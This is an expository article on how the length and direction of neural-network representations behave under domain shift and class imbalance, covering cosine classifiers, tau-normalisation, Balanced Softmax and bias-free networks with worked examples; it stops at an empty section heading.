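# Angular distance and feature norm under distribution shift

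## The length and direction of a representation

In a neural network that classifies images, sounds or texts, all the layers but the last turn the input into a list of numbers called the representation (also called the feature vector, embedding or hidden state). The last layer turns that list into one score for each class. The representation is a vector, often with several hundred entries, so it has a length and a direction. Its length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Its direction is the vector divided by its norm.

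Networks often have to process data unlike their training data, as when a hospital replaces its cameras or a wildlife survey moves to another forest. A recurring claim about such distribution shifts is that they change the norms of representations more than the directions, so a classifier that compares only directions should be less affected than one that also uses the norm.

Jin, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Generalization through the Lens of Angular Invariance*, assume the strongest form of the claim, that within each class, directions follow the same distribution in every domain and only the norms differ. A domain here is a source of data with its own look, such as photographs or sketches. They reason that each entry of a representation responds to a visual concept, such as an eye or a tail. The direction then records how the concepts occur together, which should be stable for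 a given kind of animal, and the norm records how strongly the network responds overall, which should be higher on the training domains. This is plausible, but they motivate it with a t-SNE plot, a two-dimensional rendering of high-dimensional data. t-SNE tries to keep neighbours together and does not preserve lengths or angles measured from the origin, so the plot is weak support for either half of the assumption. *RED-Sphere* (2026), a method for diagnosing eye disease from retinal photographs, rests on a more practical version of the claim, that illumination, contrast and image quality can change the norm, so the prediction should depend on the angle.

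The advice to divide representations by their norm works only if the shift leaves their directions mostly unchanged and the norm carries little information about the class that the direction doesn't already carry. Dividing by the norm cannot undo a rotation, and it discards any class information that only the norm carries.

### Separating length from angle

Write z for a representation, r for its norm and u for its direction. Then u = z/r, and

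z = r u.

Normalising z means replacing it with u, which has length 1. Batch normalisation and layer normalisation are different operations that rescale activations using their means and variances. The vectors of length 1 in a space of d dimensions form the unit hypersphere, which in three dimensions is the surface of a globe. Only the zero vector has no direction, and programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

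For a second vector y with norm s and direction v, the cosine similarity of z and y is their inner product divided by both norms, z·y/(rs), which equals u·v. It ranges from 1 for vectors that point the same way, through 0 for perpendicular ones, to −1 for opposite ones. The angular distance θ is the angle between z and y, which is the arccosine of the cosine similarity. Since the cosine falls as the angle grows from 0° to 180°, both measures rank neighbours in the same order.

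Euclidean distance is another matter. Expanding the square gives

‖z − y‖² = r² + s² − 2rs cos θ,

and adding and subtracting 2rs turns this into

‖z − y‖² = (r − s)² + 2rs(1 − cos θ).

The first term depends only on the difference in length. The second is zero when the vectors point the same way, but it also depends on length because it is multiplied by the product rs, so the same angle contributes more when the vectors are long. *SphereVAD* (2026), a method for detecting unusual events in video, cites this mixing of norm and angle as the reason raw Euclidean distances between datasets are hard to compare.

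For unit vectors r = s = 1, and the expression shrinks to

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ.

After normalising, it no longer matters whether one compares Euclidean distances, cosines or angles. Ranjan, Castillo and Chellappa (2017) note this equivalence in *L2-constrained Softmax Loss for Discriminative Face Verification* for comparing two faces, where practitioners use both Euclidean distance and cosine similarity.

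A small example shows how much can depend on the length of a representation. Suppose one vector stands for each class, its prototype (usually the mean of the class's representations). Class A has the prototype (10, 0) and class B has (0, 5). A new input has the representation (4, 3), with norm 5. Its cosine with A is 0.8, an angle of about 37°, and its cosine with B is 0.6, about 53°. Doubling the representation to (8, 6) leaves both angles unchanged, but the nearest prototype by Euclidean distance changes from B to A.

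| Representation | Squared distance to A | Squared distance to B | Nearer prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3), norm 5 | 25 + 20 = 45 | 0 + 20 = 20 | B |
| (8, 6), norm 10 | 0 + 40 = 40 | 25 + 40 = 65 | A |
| all three vectors normalised | 0.4 | 0.8 | A |

For a representation with this direction, the nearest prototype by Euclidean distance is B when the norm is below 7.5 and A when it is above. If a dim photograph halves the norm and takes it below 7.5, the nearest prototype by Euclidean distance changes from A to B, but by angular distance it remains A. A isn't necessarily the right answer, because if members of class B have short representations, the small norm is evidence for B.

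### Where the norm can enter a decision

The last layer of most classifiers is linear. It holds a weight vector w_c and a bias b_c for each class c, and computes the score

w_c·z + b_c = r ‖w_c‖ cos θ_c + b_c,

where θ_c is the angle between the representation and the class weight. The class with the highest score wins. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

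If all the biases are zero, r multiplies every score equally. It can stretch or shrink the gaps between classes, but it can never reorder them. With weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), the representation (4, 3) gets scores of 4 and 3 and a probability of 0.73 for the first class. Doubled, it gets 8 and 6 and a probability of 0.88. Normalised, it gets 0.8 and 0.6, and the probability falls to 0.55. The winner is the same each time. (The weight vectors have norms of their own, which can differ between classes and can change the winner; they are a separate matter from r.)

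Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, prove that multiplying the vector of class scores by a constant above 1 doesn't change the top class and never lowers its probability. In a layer without biases, scaling the representation scales the score vector by the same factor, so the same is true of scaling the representation. The usual cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, so on an input that the network already classifies correctly, the loss keeps falling as long as the norm keeps growing. Wei and colleagues found that the average norm of the score vector rose during training for both familiar and unfamiliar images. A large norm may therefore be mostly a result of long training.

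With bias terms, changing the length of a representation can change the predicted class, even if its direction stays the same. If the second class in the example has a bias of 1.5, the scores at (4, 3) are 4 and 4.5, so the second class wins. At (8, 6) they are 8 and 7.5, so the first class wins. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) treats each bias as the weight on an extra entry of the representation that always equals 1. When r doubles, this entry stays at 1, so the extended vector changes direction. For this reason, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2017), in *SphereFace*, a paper on face recognition, set the biases to zero and the weights to length 1. The boundary between two classes then bisects the angle between their weight vectors, whatever the norm of the representation. *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias* (2022) removes the biases from every layer, so multiplying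 every pixel of an image by the same positive number leaves the predicted class unchanged.

Choosing the nearest prototype by Euclidean distance is equivalent to using a linear classifier with implicit biases. If μ_c is the prototype of class c, the squared distance ‖z − μ_c‖² expands to r² − 2μ_c·z + ‖μ_c‖². Since r² is the same for every class, the nearest prototype is the one that maximises μ_c·z − ‖μ_c‖²/2. The bias, −‖μ_c‖²/2, is more negative for longer prototypes, and a representation has to be long enough to overcome it, as with class A in the table.

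The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a representation lies from a class mean relative to the spread of the training data, also depends on the norm. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that for many image models small norms lead to small Mahalanobis distances, so an unfamiliar input whose representation has a small norm can be mistaken for a familiar one.

### Cosines, the scale and a bell curve on the sphere

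A cosine classifier removes the norm from the scores altogether. It normalises the representation and the class weights (or prototypes), takes the cosine for each class, and multiplies all the cosines by a constant α before the softmax:

p(c | u) = exp(α cos θ_c) / Σ_j exp(α cos θ_j).

The constant is called the scale, and many papers write it as 1/τ, where τ is the temperature. It replaces r in setting confidence, but it is the same for every input.

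Cosines never exceed 1, so without a scale the softmax can't get anywhere near certainty when there are many classes. Ranjan and colleagues work out how large α must be. Place C class directions so that any two are at least 90° apart, which is possible if C is less than twice the number of dimensions. In their arrangement a representation that points exactly at its own class has a cosine of −1 with one opposite class and 0 with the other C − 2. Ignoring the tiny contribution of the opposite class, the correct class gets the probability e^α/(e^α + C − 2). To reach a probability p, the scale must be

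α = log( p(C − 2)/(1 − p) ).

For p = 0.9 this comes to about 4.3 with ten classes and 9.1 with a thousand. With α = 1, accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard set of face pairs, was only 86.37%, while the best system in the paper reached 99.78%. When the network learned α, the value became too high, and a lower fixed value did better. *CosFace* (2018), another face-recognition method, also favours a fixed scale and derives a lower bound for it. A very large scale leaves the loss with almost nothing to correct, since at α = 64 a lead of 0.2 in cosine already gives near-certainty. *DAL* (2026), which works with imbalanced medical images, argues for an intermediate value.

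There is a probabilistic model behind this classifier. The von Mises-Fisher distribution is the counterpart on the hypersphere of a round bell curve, with a mean direction μ and a concentration κ. Its density at a direction u is

p(u | μ, κ) = C_d(κ) exp(κ μ·u), with C_d(κ) = κ^(d/2 − 1) / ( (2π)^(d/2) I_(d/2 − 1)(κ) ),

where I is a modified Bessel function of the first kind. The constant C_d(κ) only makes the total probability 1. *Learning over von Mises-Fisher Distributions via a Wasserstein-like Geometry* (2025) gives a quick way to see where the formula comes from. Take an ordinary Gaussian centred on μ with the same variance, 1/κ, in all directions, and keep only the points on the hypersphere. The Gaussian's exponent is −κ‖u − μ‖²/2, and by the identity for unit vectors this equals κ μ·u − κ.

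At κ = 0 every direction is equally likely, and a larger κ concentrates the points more tightly around μ. In three dimensions, half the points lie within about 21° of μ at κ = 10, and within about 7° at κ = 100. The spread for a given κ also depends on the dimension. With 512 dimensions and κ = 10, the average cosine with μ is about 0.02, so the points are spread almost evenly over the sphere.

Now give each class its own mean direction μ_c, a shared κ and a share π_c of the data. Bayes' rule yields

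p(c | u) = π_c exp(κ μ_c·u) / Σ_j π_j exp(κ μ_j·u),

which is a cosine classifier with scale κ, plus a term log π_c in each score that acts as a bias. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) adopts the same density and concludes that classification depends only on the angle to the prototypes. That is right if the classes are equally common. If they aren't, class frequencies come back in through π_c even though the norm is gone. The model also takes each class to be round, with all directions at the same angle from μ_c equally likely, and real classes needn't oblige.

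### What can shift, and how to score the result

"Shift" covers several situations, and an eye clinic could encounter all of them. When the clinic buys a new camera, the diseases stay the same but the photographs look different, which is called domain shift. When it starts screening the general public, it sees a much larger share of healthy eyes than the hospital that supplied the training data, though each disease looks the same as before. This change in class frequencies is called label shift. A patient may also have a disease that was absent from the training data, in which case none of the classifier's possible answers is correct. Jin and colleagues use "domain shift" for any difference between the training and test distributions, but the narrower sense is more useful here because the three cases may affect norm and direction differently.

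The term out-of-distribution (OOD) refers to two tasks with nearly opposite aims. In OOD generalisation, the system should identify a disease correctly even when the images come from a new camera. In OOD detection, it should flag a patient whose disease it never learned. A representation that barely changes when the input is unusual is ideal for generalisation but may be useless for detection, so evidence that normalising helps with one task is not evidence that it helps with the other.

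Researchers usually measure generalisation by accuracy on a domain left out of training. An OOD detector needs different measures because it gives each input a familiarity score and accepts the input if the score clears a threshold. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of familiar inputs pass; lower is better. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a chosen threshold, is the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random OOD input, so 0.5 (or 50%) is chance and 1 is perfect.

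AUROC and FPR95 can give very different impressions of the same detector. Wei and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used house-number photographs from SVHN as OOD inputs. AUROC was 93.48%, which sounds respectable, but FPR95 was 50.33%, so the detector mistook about half the house numbers for in-distribution images. Normalising the score vector during training raised AUROC to 98.47% and lowered FPR95 to 8.03%.

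### Training on the unit hypersphere

Fixing the norm at 1 became common in face recognition, where a system has to compare people it never saw in training and so depends on the distance between two representations. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a network so that this distance tracked the similarity of faces. By 2017 practitioners commonly normalised representations at test time but not in training, and Ranjan and colleagues fixed the norm in training as well. Liu and colleagues normalised only the class weights, while *NormFace* and *CosFace* also normalised the representations. *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Non-Parametric Instance-level Discrimination* (2018) applied the constraint to unlabelled images, treating each image as its own class. Contrastive learning, which pulls two altered copies of an image together and pushes other images away, kept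 the constraint. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, analysed how that training arranges points on the sphere. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) learns class prototypes on the hypersphere and reports gains over ordinary cross-entropy training on imbalanced data.

Wang and Isola show that, as the number of contrasting images grows without limit, the contrastive loss splits into two parts. One rewards alignment, meaning that the two copies of an image land close together, and the other rewards uniformity, meaning that the representations spread evenly over the hypersphere. They measure alignment by the average distance between copies, raised to a chosen power, and uniformity by the logarithm of the average of exp(−t‖u − v‖²) over random pairs, where t is a positive constant. Lower is better for both.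 Among 306 networks trained on STL-10, an image dataset, the best performers had low values on both measures. Optimising the two measures directly gave 81.15% accuracy on STL-10, against 80.46% for the best purely contrastive loss, and 74.60% against 72.80% on a hundred-class subset of ImageNet. Direct optimisation did worse at classifying the sentiment of film reviews, with 73.76% against 77.51%.

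These experiments examine how best to arrange points on the hypersphere. The image networks all produce unit vectors, so the comparisons don't measure the effect of letting the norm vary. The image tests also use the same datasets as the training, with no change of domain. Wang and Isola give one reason for fixing the norm, which is that a network could otherwise make the softmax arbitrarily sharp by scaling up its representations. But they add that, as far as they know, nobody has rigorously explained why the unit hypersphere is a good space for representations.

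## How class frequencies affect norms, and what normalising removes

As the previous section explained, the cross-entropy loss on a correctly classified example keeps falling as the representation gets longer. To see how strongly training pushes in that direction, take a linear last layer without biases, where class c has the score r w_c·u, and let p_c be the softmax probability of that class. The loss on an example of class y is L = −log p_y. Its derivative with respect to a score is p_c for each wrong class and p_y − 1 for the right one, so the chain rule gives

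∂L/∂r = Σ_c p_c w_c·u − w_y·u = −Σ_c p_c (w_y − w_c)·u.

If the network classifies the example correctly, w_y·u is larger than w_c·u for every wrong class. The derivative is then negative, and since gradient descent moves against the derivative, r grows. Take the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) again, with the representation (4, 3). If the first class is right, the derivative is −0.054, and at (8, 6) it is −0.024. The pull weakens as the wrong class loses probability, but it never reaches zero. If the second class is right, the derivative at (4, 3) is +0.146 and the step shortens the representation. (With more than two classes, a misclassified example can still get longer, if one wrong class leads narrowly and the others trail far behind.)

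The formula gives the pressure on r with everything else fixed. A real network can't adjust r alone, because the same parameters also determine the direction. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, also discourages r from growing without limit. Still, the pressure to increase r acts mainly on examples that the network gets right, which is one reason some researchers use the norm as a measure of confidence.

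### Longer weight vectors for frequent classes

Class frequencies affect the class weights more directly. In each pass through the data, every example of class c pulls w_c towards its own representation with strength 1 − p_c, and every example of another class pushes w_c away from its representation with strength p_c. ImageNet-LT, a subset of the ImageNet photograph collection, has 1,000 classes with between 5 and 1,280 training images each. In each pass, five examples pull the weight vector of its smallest class towards their representations, and more than 115,000 push it away from theirs.

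Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, found that in networks trained on ImageNet-LT, larger classes tended to have longer weight vectors. They then froze the representations and retrained the last layer, sampling every class equally often. The weight norms came out almost equal, with those of the rarest classes slightly larger. Only the last layer and its sampling had changed, so this is good evidence that the unequal sampling caused the unequal norms. Li, Cheung and Jiang (2023), in *Feature-Balanced Loss for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*, conclude that the weight vectors of tail classes always shrink. That is too strong, because a gradient update can also lengthen a vector that already points in the direction of the update.

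Suppose a head class has a weight vector of length 2 and a tail class has one of length 1, at right angles to it. An input of norm 1 lies 60° from the head weight and 30° from the tail weight. Its scores are 2 cos 60° = 1.0 for the head class and cos 30° = 0.87 for the tail class, so it is assigned to the head class even though it points much closer to the tail weight. If the weights were normalised, the scores would be the cosines alone, 0.50 and 0.87, and the input would be assigned to the tail class. Between the two weight vectors, the unnormalised decision boundary lies 63° from the head weight and 27° from the tail weight. With equal lengths, it would lie 45° from each.

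Normalising the weights makes this correction, but normalising the representation doesn't, because r multiplies both scores equally. A cosine classifier normalises both the weights and the representation, so a gain on imbalanced data doesn't show that the norm of the representation was the problem.

### Are the representations of rare classes shorter?

Accounts differ on this. Li and colleagues reason that short weight vectors give tail classes unfairly low scores, and that longer representations would compensate. Their Feature-Balanced Loss subtracts

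α (log n_max − log n_j) / r

from the score of class j during training, where n_j is the number of training images in the class and n_max is the number in the largest class. (Here α sets the strength of the penalty and isn't the scale of a cosine classifier.) The largest class has no penalty and the smallest has the heaviest. Since the penalty shrinks as r grows, training on tail images favours long representations. The strength α grows with the square of the training time, so the network learns mostly from the head classes at first.

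On CIFAR-10-LT, with 100 times as many images in the largest class as in the smallest, Li and colleagues' loss raised accuracy from 71.07% with ordinary training to 82.46%. Accuracy on the rarest class rose from 44.6% to 81.9%, while accuracy on the most frequent class fell from 91.0% to 88.1%. The loss also lengthened representations more for rarer classes. Because this finding compares two ways of training, it doesn't establish that ordinary training leaves representations of rare classes shorter than those of frequent classes.

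For training images, a simple argument suggests the opposite. Suppose training penalises the squared lengths of weight vectors and representations equally, and each example needs the same score from its own class. Lengthening a class's weight vector raises the scores of all n examples but adds to the penalty once, whereas lengthening their representations adds to it n times. If the weight vector and representations point in the same direction, the total penalty is smallest when the weight norm is proportional to n^(1/4) and the representation norm to n^(−1/4). For a head class of 1,280 images and a tail class of 5, the head weight would be four times as long as the tail weight, and the head representations a quarter as long as the tail representations. This is only a rough guide, because real training penalises the layers' parameters, not the representations.

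A test image from a tail class may behave differently because the network has seen few images like it and often misclassifies it, so a strong response isn't guaranteed. Li and colleagues plot distributions for test images, so their results needn't conflict with the budget argument. Norms also differ between classes on balanced ImageNet, so a gap between one head class and one tail class isn't necessarily an effect of frequency.

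### Rescaling the weights after training

Kang and colleagues correct the weight norms of a finished network with a method they call τ-normalisation. It replaces each class weight with

w_c / ‖w_c‖^τ,

whose length is ‖w_c‖^(1 − τ). At τ = 0 nothing changes, and at τ = 1 all weights have length 1. In the example with lengths 2 and 1, the tail class wins once τ exceeds 0.21. (The τ here is an exponent and has nothing to do with the temperature of a softmax.) The method needs no further training, only a search for a good τ on held-out images. Kang and colleagues also drop the bias terms, which they found to have a negligible effect.

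They tested it on ImageNet-LT, on the scene collection Places-LT and on iNaturalist 2018, a naturally imbalanced set of species photographs. Each test set has the same number of images per class. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with classes grouped by number of training images.

| Dataset and weights | Over 100 images | 20 to 100 | Under 20 | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT, unchanged | 65.9 | 37.5 | 7.7 | 44.4 |
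| ImageNet-LT, τ = 0.7 | 59.1 | 46.9 | 30.7 | 49.4 |
| Places-LT, unchanged | 45.7 | 27.3 | 8.2 | 30.2 |
| Places-LT, τ = 0.8 | 37.8 | 40.7 | 31.8 | 37.9 |
| iNaturalist 2018, unchanged | 72.2 | 63.0 | 57.2 | 61.7 |
| iNaturalist 2018, τ = 0.3 | 65.6 | 65.3 | 65.9 | 65.6 |

Accuracy on the rarest classes of ImageNet-LT and Places-LT roughly quadruples, while accuracy on the frequent classes falls by 6.6 to 7.9 points on all three datasets. In another variant, Kang and colleagues kept the class directions and learned one scaling factor per class on balanced samples. This variant reached 49.9% overall accuracy on ImageNet-LT, against 49.5% for retraining the whole last layer, so adjusting the lengths alone worked as well there as relearning both lengths and directions.

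The best τ was below 1 each time, and accuracy on frequent classes fell steeply as τ rose. At τ = 1, the predictions are the same as those of a cosine classifier with the same class directions. Removing the lengths completely probably overcorrects, because training had fitted the lengths and directions to each other.

### Cosine classifiers trained on imbalanced data

Fixing the weight norms from the start of training prevents bias from building up in them, but it has improved accuracy on rare classes much less than rescaling the weights after training. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Class Activation Maps for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*, gave every class weight the same length g while training on ImageNet-LT, and left the representations unnormalised. At the best g, accuracy on classes with fewer than 20 images was 14.2%, compared with 12.0% for an ordinary linear layer.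 Kang and colleagues got 30.7% with the same architecture by rescaling the weights after training.

This is probably because cross-entropy is lower when scores reflect class frequencies. If an image is ambiguous between a common and a rare class, the common class is more likely to be correct on the training data. An ordinary layer can favour common classes partly through the lengths of its weight vectors, and later rescaling can remove that part. When the lengths are fixed, the layer has to favour them through the class directions, which normalising doesn't change.

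Results from a full cosine classifier support this explanation. Iscen, Araujo and colleagues (2021), in *Class-Balanced Distillation for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*, normalised both the weights and the representations. After training on the natural frequencies of ImageNet-LT, the classifier got 66.6% on frequent classes and 13.0% on rare ones. They then froze the network and retrained only the classifier on class-balanced batches, which changed the figures to 62.9% and 25.7%. Norms played no part in either classifier, so the gain of almost 13 points on rare classes came from turning the class weights. (Kang and colleagues report 29.3% on rare classes for a cosine classifier of their own, but they don't state how they sampled its training images.)

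The scale determines how large an angle a given imbalance is worth. Under the von Mises-Fisher model of the previous section, with equal concentrations, the boundary between a head class and a tail class lies where

α (cos θ_tail − cos θ_head) = log(n_head / n_tail).

For classes with 1,280 and 5 images, the right-hand side is log 256, about 5.5. The tail class needs a lead in cosine of 0.55 at a scale of 10, 0.35 at 16 and 0.18 at 30. The same imbalance therefore puts the tail class at a larger angular disadvantage when the scale is small, while a very large scale leaves the loss with little to correct. Zhang and colleagues tried values of g from 1/32 to 32 and found that both extremes hurt the rarer classes most. The best value was 0.5, applied to representations of unrestricted length. In a second stage, they also normalised the representations and used 16. Overall accuracy was 48.1% with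 the best fixed value and 42.8% when the network learned a single shared g.

Balanced Softmax, which Ren and colleagues introduced in 2020, takes account of the frequencies explicitly. If s_c is the score of class c and π_c its share of the training data, the loss is

L = −log( π_y exp(s_y) / Σ_c π_c exp(s_c) ).

This is Bayes' rule again, with log π_c added to each score. During training, these terms account for the class frequencies, so the cosines need not reflect them. At test time the user omits the terms, which makes the predictions suited to equally common classes.

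Feature-Balanced Loss is closely related to Balanced Softmax. Apart from a constant that cancels in the softmax, its penalty is the log π_c term of Balanced Softmax multiplied by α/r. Much of its benefit may therefore come from the frequency correction rather than from longer representations. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, simply correcting the scores by class frequency got 80.92% on CIFAR-10-LT, against 82.46% for Feature-Balanced Loss and 71.07% for ordinary training. The gap between the simple correction and Feature-Balanced Loss was larger on iNaturalist 2018, at 66.36% against 69.90%.

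In July 2026, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, in *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition*, tested how well these corrections work without norms, using a cosine classifier with a scale of 30. In the second stage, they froze the network and retrained only the class directions, using batches in which every class was equally likely to appear. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

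| Dataset and training | Frequent classes | Rare classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-LT, cross-entropy | 65.89 | 9.86 | 37.33 |
| CIFAR-100-LT, Balanced Softmax | 61.85 | 19.91 | 40.73 |
| CIFAR-100-LT, directions retrained | 57.16 | 25.06 | 41.07 |
| ImageNet-LT, cross-entropy | 68.82 | 22.42 | 46.00 |
| ImageNet-LT, Balanced Softmax | 63.56 | 38.21 | 51.01 |
| ImageNet-LT, directions retrained | 54.49 | 45.13 | 49.37 |

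With plain cross-entropy the cosine classifier still strongly favours frequent classes. Some of that gap would exist under any loss, because a handful of images is a poor basis for learning a class. But Balanced Softmax roughly doubles rare-class accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT with the same images, so a good part of the gap was frequency bias in the angles. (The overall accuracies equal the plain average over three groups of classes, which suggests groups of equal size. The rare-class figures are therefore not comparable with those of Kang and colleagues.)

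The gain from the second stage is harder to interpret because that stage corrects for frequency twice. Its batches are already balanced, yet the loss still contains log π_c, which pushes the scores of rare classes above what equal frequencies would justify. On Places-LT, the rare classes end up ahead of the frequent ones, with 28.39% against 26.24%. Terven and colleagues did not run the second stage with ordinary cross-entropy, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from better directions and how much from overcorrection.

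### How imbalance changes the angles

With balanced classes and long training, the last layer tends towards what researchers call neural collapse. The representations of each class contract to their mean, and the centred class means have equal lengths and equal angles between them, as do the class weights. With four classes, every pair of class weights is about 109° apart. Imbalance makes both the lengths and the angles unequal.

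Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, studied an extreme effect of class imbalance, which they named minority collapse. They replaced the network with a simpler optimisation problem in which the last-layer representations and class weights are free vectors with a limit on their average squared length. Some classes have n_A examples each and the others have n_B. As n_A/n_B grows without limit and the number of classes stays fixed, the weight vectors of the rare classes become identical. The proof covers only this limit in the simplified model, but in numerical experiments the collapse occurred at finite ratios. Rescaling cannot separate two classes whose weight vectors are equal, because the vectors have the same direction as well as the same length.

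In *Imbalance Trouble*, Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues (2022) derived the arrangement of class weights and representations for any class sizes, treating the representations as free variables and using cross-entropy in the limit where the penalty on lengths goes to zero. They proved that every training example gets the same pattern of scores, however rare its class. Up to a common factor, its own class scores 1 − 1/C and each of the other classes scores −1/C, where C is the number of classes. The class sizes do affect the lengths and angles of the weights and representations that produce these scores. Let N be the diagonal matrix of class sizes and P the matrix that subtracts a vector's mean from each of its entries. It follows from their result that the inner products between class weights are proportional to the matrix (PNP)^(1/2), and those between class representations to its pseudo-inverse.

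For two head classes and two tail classes, one can work this out by hand.

| Quantity | All classes equal | Head classes 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Head weight norm ÷ tail weight norm | 1 | 1.7 |
| Head representation norm ÷ tail representation norm | 1 | 0.4 |
| Angle between the two tail weights | 109° | 56° |
| Angle between the two head weights | 109° | 118° |
| Angle from a tail representation to its own class weight | 0° | 47° |
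| Angle from a head representation to its own class weight | 0° | 9° |

Head classes have longer weights and tail classes have longer representations, consistent with the budget argument. The angles change just as much as the norms. The tail weights move closer together but stay distinct at any finite imbalance ratio, and at 10,000 to 1 they are still 19° apart. Minority collapse at moderate ratios therefore depends on a sufficiently strong penalty or limit on lengths. Thrampoulidis and colleagues caution that real networks approach the geometry they describe less closely as the imbalance grows.

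In the same example, the representations of the two tail classes are 150° apart, even though their weights are only 56° apart. This suggests that class means may sometimes be better prototypes than learned weights. Kang and colleagues got 28.1% accuracy on the rarest classes of ImageNet-LT by choosing the class mean with the highest cosine, compared with 7.7% using the learned weights. However, the model describes training examples, and a mean over five images can be far from the typical test image.

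Imbalance can also distort the representation. In *Normalizing Batch Normalization for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Bao, Kang and colleagues (2025) examined a photograph of a fountain pen, a rare class, that their network mistook for an eraser, a frequent class. Some entries of the representation responded specifically to fountain pens, but more weakly than other entries responded to erasers. Weakening only some entries changes the vector's direction. For example, if a representation has only two entries, 3 for pen and 4 for eraser, it lies 53° from the pen axis. Halving the pen entry increases the angle to 69°, and dividing the vector by its norm does not reverse this change.

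Bao and colleagues trace low accuracy on rare classes to batch normalisation, which standardises each entry over a batch of images, then multiplies it by one learned number and adds another. Few images train the numbers that belong to rare classes, so these numbers tend to stay small. They treat all the multipliers in a layer as one vector and learn its direction separately from its length, and they do the same for the added numbers. They report higher accuracy on rare classes without a loss on frequent ones. Their method normalises parameters inside the network but does not constrain the norm of the final representation.

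### When the frequencies are real

All of these accuracies come from test sets in which every class counts equally. If the imbalance in the training data also exists where the system is deployed, a preference for frequent classes is partly correct, and removing it lowers accuracy.

Liu and Liu (2021), in *Investigate the Essence of Long-Tailed Recognition from a Unified Perspective*, derive the best boundary between two classes with bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions of the same spread. For round distributions with standard deviation σ and means a distance d apart, the boundary lies halfway between the means when the classes are equally common. Otherwise it moves towards the rarer class by

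(σ²/d) log(n_head / n_tail).

Take an eye clinic that sees nine healthy eyes for every diseased one, and suppose that the class means are two standard deviations apart. A boundary at the midpoint classifies 84% of each group correctly, so 84% overall. The formula moves the boundary by 1.1 standard deviations. The clinic then gets 98% of the healthy eyes and 46% of the diseased eyes right, which is 93% overall. On a test set with equal numbers of both, the same boundary would get only 72%. (A missed disease is usually worse than a false alarm, so the clinic may still prefer the midpoint, but then the reason is the cost of the errors.)

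The shift also grows as the means get closer, so a rare class that resembles a frequent one is affected most. Liu and Liu kept one class of CIFAR-10 at 100 images and increased the other nine from 100 to 5,000 each. Accuracy on the small class did not clearly decline, perhaps because the extra images also improved the representations. In another experiment, they blended images of the rarest class into images of the most frequent one without changing the labels. Accuracy on the rarest class fell as the share of blended images rose.

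On ImageNet-LT, Kang and colleagues found that τ-normalisation with τ = 0.7 lowered accuracy by 6.8 points on classes with over 100 training images and raised it by 9.4 points on classes with 20 to 100. If all test images came from these two groups, and accuracy were uniform within each group, τ-normalisation would lower overall accuracy if more than about 58% of the test images came from the larger classes.

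Weight norms are a crude way to favour frequent classes, even where favouring them is right. Bayes' rule adds a fixed amount to the score of each class, log π_c, where π_c is the class's frequency. The norm of a weight vector instead multiplies the cosine, so a longer vector gives an advantage that grows with the norm of the representation and becomes a disadvantage when the cosine is negative. If a cosine classifier has been trained with Balanced Softmax, a user who knows the class frequencies at deployment can add their logarithms to the scores. The clinic could then use the class frequencies in the general public for screening and those among its hospital patients for referrals, without retraining the network.

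## How a change of domain affects norms

In an idealised network made only of weight matrices and ReLUs, a change of domain can multiply the norms of all representations by the same number without changing their directions. A ReLU sets the negative entries of a vector to zero and keeps the others.

### When contrast changes only the norm

Suppose that no layer has a bias. If the input x is multiplied by a positive number a, the product W₁x is multiplied by a as well. The signs of its entries stay the same, so the ReLU zeroes the same entries as before and passes on the rest, a times as large. The same happens in every later layer, which gives

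f(ax) = W_L ReLU(W_(L−1) … ReLU(W₁ax)) = a f(x).

A network is positively homogeneous, or scale equivariant, if multiplying its input by a positive number a also multiplies its output by a. *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks* (Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2019) proves this property for ReLU networks without additive constants, including networks with skip connections, which add or join the outputs of different layers. If such a network represents x as ru, where r is the norm and u is a unit vector, it represents ax as (ar)u. Halving the contrast therefore halves the norm but leaves the direction unchanged, so a classifier that compares only angles gives the same answer.

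Lowering an image's contrast affects the network's input differently from dimming the image. Image pipelines usually subtract a fixed value k from each pixel p, so the network receives x = p − k. Lowering the contrast around k changes p to k + a(p − k), so the network receives ax. Dimming the image changes p to ap, so the network receives ax + (a − 1)k. The extra constant can change the feature's direction even in a network without biases.

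Mohan and colleagues wanted networks that could remove noise from photographs at noise levels not seen in training. They compared four architectures with and without additive constants (biases). The networks with biases worked well at the trained noise levels but badly outside them, while the bias-free networks kept working. One bias-free network trained on noise with a standard deviation of up to 10 (on a pixel scale of 0 to 255) still performed well at 90.

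For a given input x, the output of a ReLU network is Ax + b, where b collects the effect of all the biases. Mohan and colleagues found that b stayed small at the trained noise levels and grew sharply beyond them. Biases that do no harm on familiar data can therefore dominate on unfamiliar data, at least in denoising. *Towards Robust Image Denoising with Scale Equivariance* (2025) uses a network of standard convolutions and ReLUs to apply the same idea to noise that varies across an image.

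### Biases, batch normalisation and layer normalisation

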